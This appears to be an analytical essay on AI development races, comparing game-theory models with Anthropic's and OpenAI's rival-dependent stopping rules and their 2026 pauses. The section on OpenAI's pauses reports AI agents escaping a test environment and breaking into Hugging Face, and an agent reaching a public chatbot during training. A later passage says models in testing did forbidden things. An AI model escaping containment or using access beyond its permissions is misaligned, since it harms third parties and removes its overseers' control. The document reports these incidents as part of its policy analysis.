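Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical races. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed the United States how close the two programs were. President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, then accelerated the American program, which launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear program. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

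Secrecy had the opposite effect on long-range missiles. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965, which suggests that correcting a false belief may not stop a race once it has started.

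These cases are weak evidence for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate its predictions, and the cases differed in many other ways. The missile case also involved deliberate deception, whereas states in the model know the true range of possible capabilities. The early history of the atomic bomb fits the claim about decisiveness somewhat better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. American scientists began to conceal their work around 1940, as a bomb came to seem achievable.

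### Capability and conduct

The models give different results for visibility largely because their players learn different things. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms start level and advance at the same speed, so each knows the other's capability as long as the other is still racing. But a firm may not know whether its rival has stopped. If it finds out quickly, it can respond by holding back too. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the states choose their safety levels only once, so neither can respond to what the other does. Information about capability only helps a state judge how much it could gain by cutting safety.

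In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms begin level and agree on a path, so a firm that can see a rival's hidden internal capability learns both how close the rival is and whether it has kept to that path. Learning that the rival is close does no harm, since pacing requires the firms to stay close. Without such an agreement, two developers might learn from the same disclosure that they are nearly level and start to rush. It may be safer to agree on a pace before disclosing progress.

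An evaluator might also be able to confirm that a developer has paused, or has stayed within an agreed limit, without revealing how its systems compare with a rival's. This would preserve most of the benefit in Fudenberg and Koh's models while giving close rivals less reason to cut safety. Keeping the comparison private would be harder if the limit were a level of capability, because confirming that a developer had just reached it would show rivals where that developer stood.

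Good information about a rival's conduct helps a player only if the player is racing because of that rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But they also cite the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose.

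## Developers' stopping rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that make their precautions depend partly on what competitors do. Each company wrote its rules voluntarily and decides when they apply, so they bind far less than a law would. But they come close to a real player's written best response, because each company has said in advance how it would react to certain actions by its rivals.

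### What the companies have written

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its earliest policy specified a buffer, a sixfold margin in scale between current models and the point at which they would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024. Its explanation, in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is unrelated to rivals: the science of testing models was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

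In the earlier policy, however, Anthropic warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, went further and set out commitments related to competitors in an appendix. Version 3.4, from July, keeps the appendix. Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic says this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for.

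OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets requirements for the company's own models, but OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust them if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it published a separate document on its legal obligations in 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Company | What triggers the rule | What the company may or must do | Closest model |
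|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its lead: it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Armstrong and colleagues' leader, whose safety depends on its lead |
| Anthropic | Rivals' safeguards: strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, with a delay if necessary | The mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model |
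| Anthropic | One rival's better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | No close match |
| OpenAI | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own requirements, on four conditions | The spiral of cuts in Armstrong and colleagues' race |

### The case Anthropic's rules leave open

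Anthropic's rules don't require a delay if it has no clear lead and at least one serious competitor is careless or cannot show that it is careful. Those conditions describe a close race between companies that distrust each other, which is the most dangerous situation in many of the models. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). Rivals can't count on a pause, though, because Anthropic has not promised one.

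The rules that can require a delay also start to apply very late. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In July, Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms that let capability get far ahead of safety may no longer find it worthwhile to stop, so a rule that starts to apply at this point could come too late.

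The rules about Anthropic's lead and its rivals' safeguards resemble a strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader waits for its rival and then paces with it. But that leader may wait on a fairly small chance that its rival will cooperate, whereas Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would do so is 41%.

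If two companies both followed the rule about rivals' safeguards, neither would have to delay while both lacked strong safeguards. But if one adopted strong safeguards and could prove it, the other would have to match them. The rule could therefore spread caution from one company to another, but one of them would have to go first and accept the disadvantage.

### Risk that would exist anyway

Anthropic also allows itself to proceed when industry-wide danger is high, on the ground that its own systems add little to it. It calls this marginal risk analysis. The reasoning resembles that in Tan's race, where a danger that exists no matter who deploys does not affect any player's decision.

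Every company can use the same argument. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 41%, and it would fall to zero if all five stopped. If only one stopped, it would fall to about 34%, so each company can truthfully say that it adds less than 7 percentage points.

Anthropic puts some limits on its use of this argument. If it relies on the argument, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision. These steps would make the reasoning visible, but five companies could still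 all reach the same conclusion.

### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI attaches four conditions to its exception. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective (presumably than the rival's).

Outsiders can check OpenAI's trigger more easily than Anthropic's, because a release is public while a lead depends on what competitors have not yet shown anyone. OpenAI would also have to announce that it was using the exception. Anthropic's duty to delay ends when its own belief about its lead changes, and outsiders might learn of that change only later, because Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months.

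OpenAI's last condition blocks part of the spiral in Armstrong and colleagues' race, since a company that always stays more careful than its rival never undercuts it. Two companies with the same exception could not use it against each other as long as their safeguards remained comparable. But a third company with weak safeguards could allow both to weaken theirs toward its level. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because each company could find that its own change added little risk, like the five companies in the example above.

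### Arguments over conditional rules

A stopping rule that depends on what rivals do is easier to keep than an unconditional one. A promise to pause whatever others do becomes very hard to keep if they continue, and the company that made it can rewrite it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a further problem with the old policy. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a capability threshold, it might have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. This gave it an incentive not to make the declaration, which could have hidden the true level of risk.

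The new rules don't remove that incentive. If a company must delay when it has both a highly capable model and a clear lead, it has a reason to doubt that it has either. Critics can also fairly object that a rule tied to a lead gives the least protection when the race is closest. The old promise at least gave the public a fixed standard for judging Anthropic, even if competition might eventually have forced the company to abandon it.

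Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's exception drew criticism as well. It does have one advantage over Anthropic's approach, which is that it favors caution when little is known about competitors. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until somebody shows that a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's rules require a delay only after somebody shows that the company is ahead or that its rivals are careful.

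Part of the disagreement is about whether rivals are the real reason developers continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

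In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he was wrong. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to state whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Hassabis answered "I think so" to a similar question. If AI's benefits and Amodei's confidence in safety are reason enough to continue, no promise from a rival would make Anthropic stop, though it might still agree to slow down.

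### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Both companies changed their pace in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to a METR investigation described in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios reported that month that the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models meant for deployment. OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's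 president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links this pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6 Astra's successor after the successor did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame. By late November, OpenAI had released two newer models, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Those releases don't show when the pause ended, because OpenAI may have trained the models before the pause.

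OpenAI later wrote that the September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards. If that account is accurate, it paused without any promise that rivals would do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a rival certain to race would not pause.

However, a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's servers has good reason to stop them even if it has no competitors, because it could face lawsuits, lose customers, or suffer the next breach itself. The models leave out these private losses. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that a developer will stop when its own systems have visibly failed, but not how it would respond if a rival slowed down. The claim that pausing puts OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage also comes from OpenAI itself, which has an interest in emphasizing it because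 it is calling for common rules.

### A commitment that a rival matched

Altman began to discuss a joint slowdown before the September pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay in favor of voluntary slowdowns until the labs had common safety standards.

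Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared in the same month and proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same commitment.

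This is the clearest case of reciprocity in the episode, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than pausing. In the models, such openness makes restraint possible only if it lets rivals see whether a company keeps to an agreed pace. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

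Amodei calls his theory of why competitors copy each other's precautions a "Race to the Top." He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and he claims that those companies then become much more interested in it. This could work for practices that are cheap and appeal to employees, but it is less likely to produce a long pause, which would cost a company revenue and might drive away ambitious researchers. Amodei also admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor bargain if even the most careful company's precautions are inadequate.

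The US government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also welcomed the government's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, but NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that signed in good faith would have no assurance that the others would comply.

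In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals on speed that the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find it difficult to get every leading developer to agree on one.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would affect customers sooner.

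UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also begun to train sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time, so the delay is closer to pacing than to a complete stop. The delay may also do more good than a pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because Anthropic used it to put more people to work on safety.

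This episode is more informative than OpenAI's pauses in one respect, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. But he attributed the delay to the state of Anthropic's own safeguards, not to OpenAI's earlier pause. He also promised to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, whatever its rivals did. That condition did not depend on the lead or on competitors' safeguards, so Anthropic does not seem to have been applying its written rules either.

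Incidents during model testing make any link between the companies' decisions harder to establish. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported since July that models in testing had done things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. A company that slowed down in the autumn might have been reacting to its own problems, to public alarm, or to a rival's restraint. Testing reciprocity would require a company to slow down because a competitor had, and to speed up again if the competitor did.

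Commercial motives are just as hard to rule out. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. A reputation for caution might reassure its customers, and laws requiring every company to take similar precautions would reduce the competitive disadvantage of its own. But new shareholders might not welcome a delay to the next flagship product. The stated reason may well be sincere, but the announcement is not enough to establish that.

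### Proposals for a common limit

A few hours later, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, but OpenAI did not respond to Anthropic with a delay of its own. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies continue to advance without disadvantaging the more careful ones. It did not say how anyone would enforce them. Amodei instead proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, because he thinks only law can ensure wide compliance. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by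 Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Pachocki had suggested a similar ceiling on 22 November. Developers would agree not to pass a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. This is close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Unlike the companies' current rules, the ceiling would apply regardless of who was ahead.

One measure of capability he proposed is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. On OpenAI's scale, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they would be. According to *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the score had fallen by less than 0.10 in total by the end of 2025, and an unreleased model had since reached 0.73. That is a fall of at least 0.16 in about eleven months. At that rate,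 OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two months, not much longer than Anthropic's six-week delay.

The range from 0.70 to 0.68 is not the ceiling Pachocki wants, and nobody knows whether it contains a danger threshold. He also acknowledges weaknesses in the measure. Each lab tests its models on different data, so the scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, may not change the score, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more capable.
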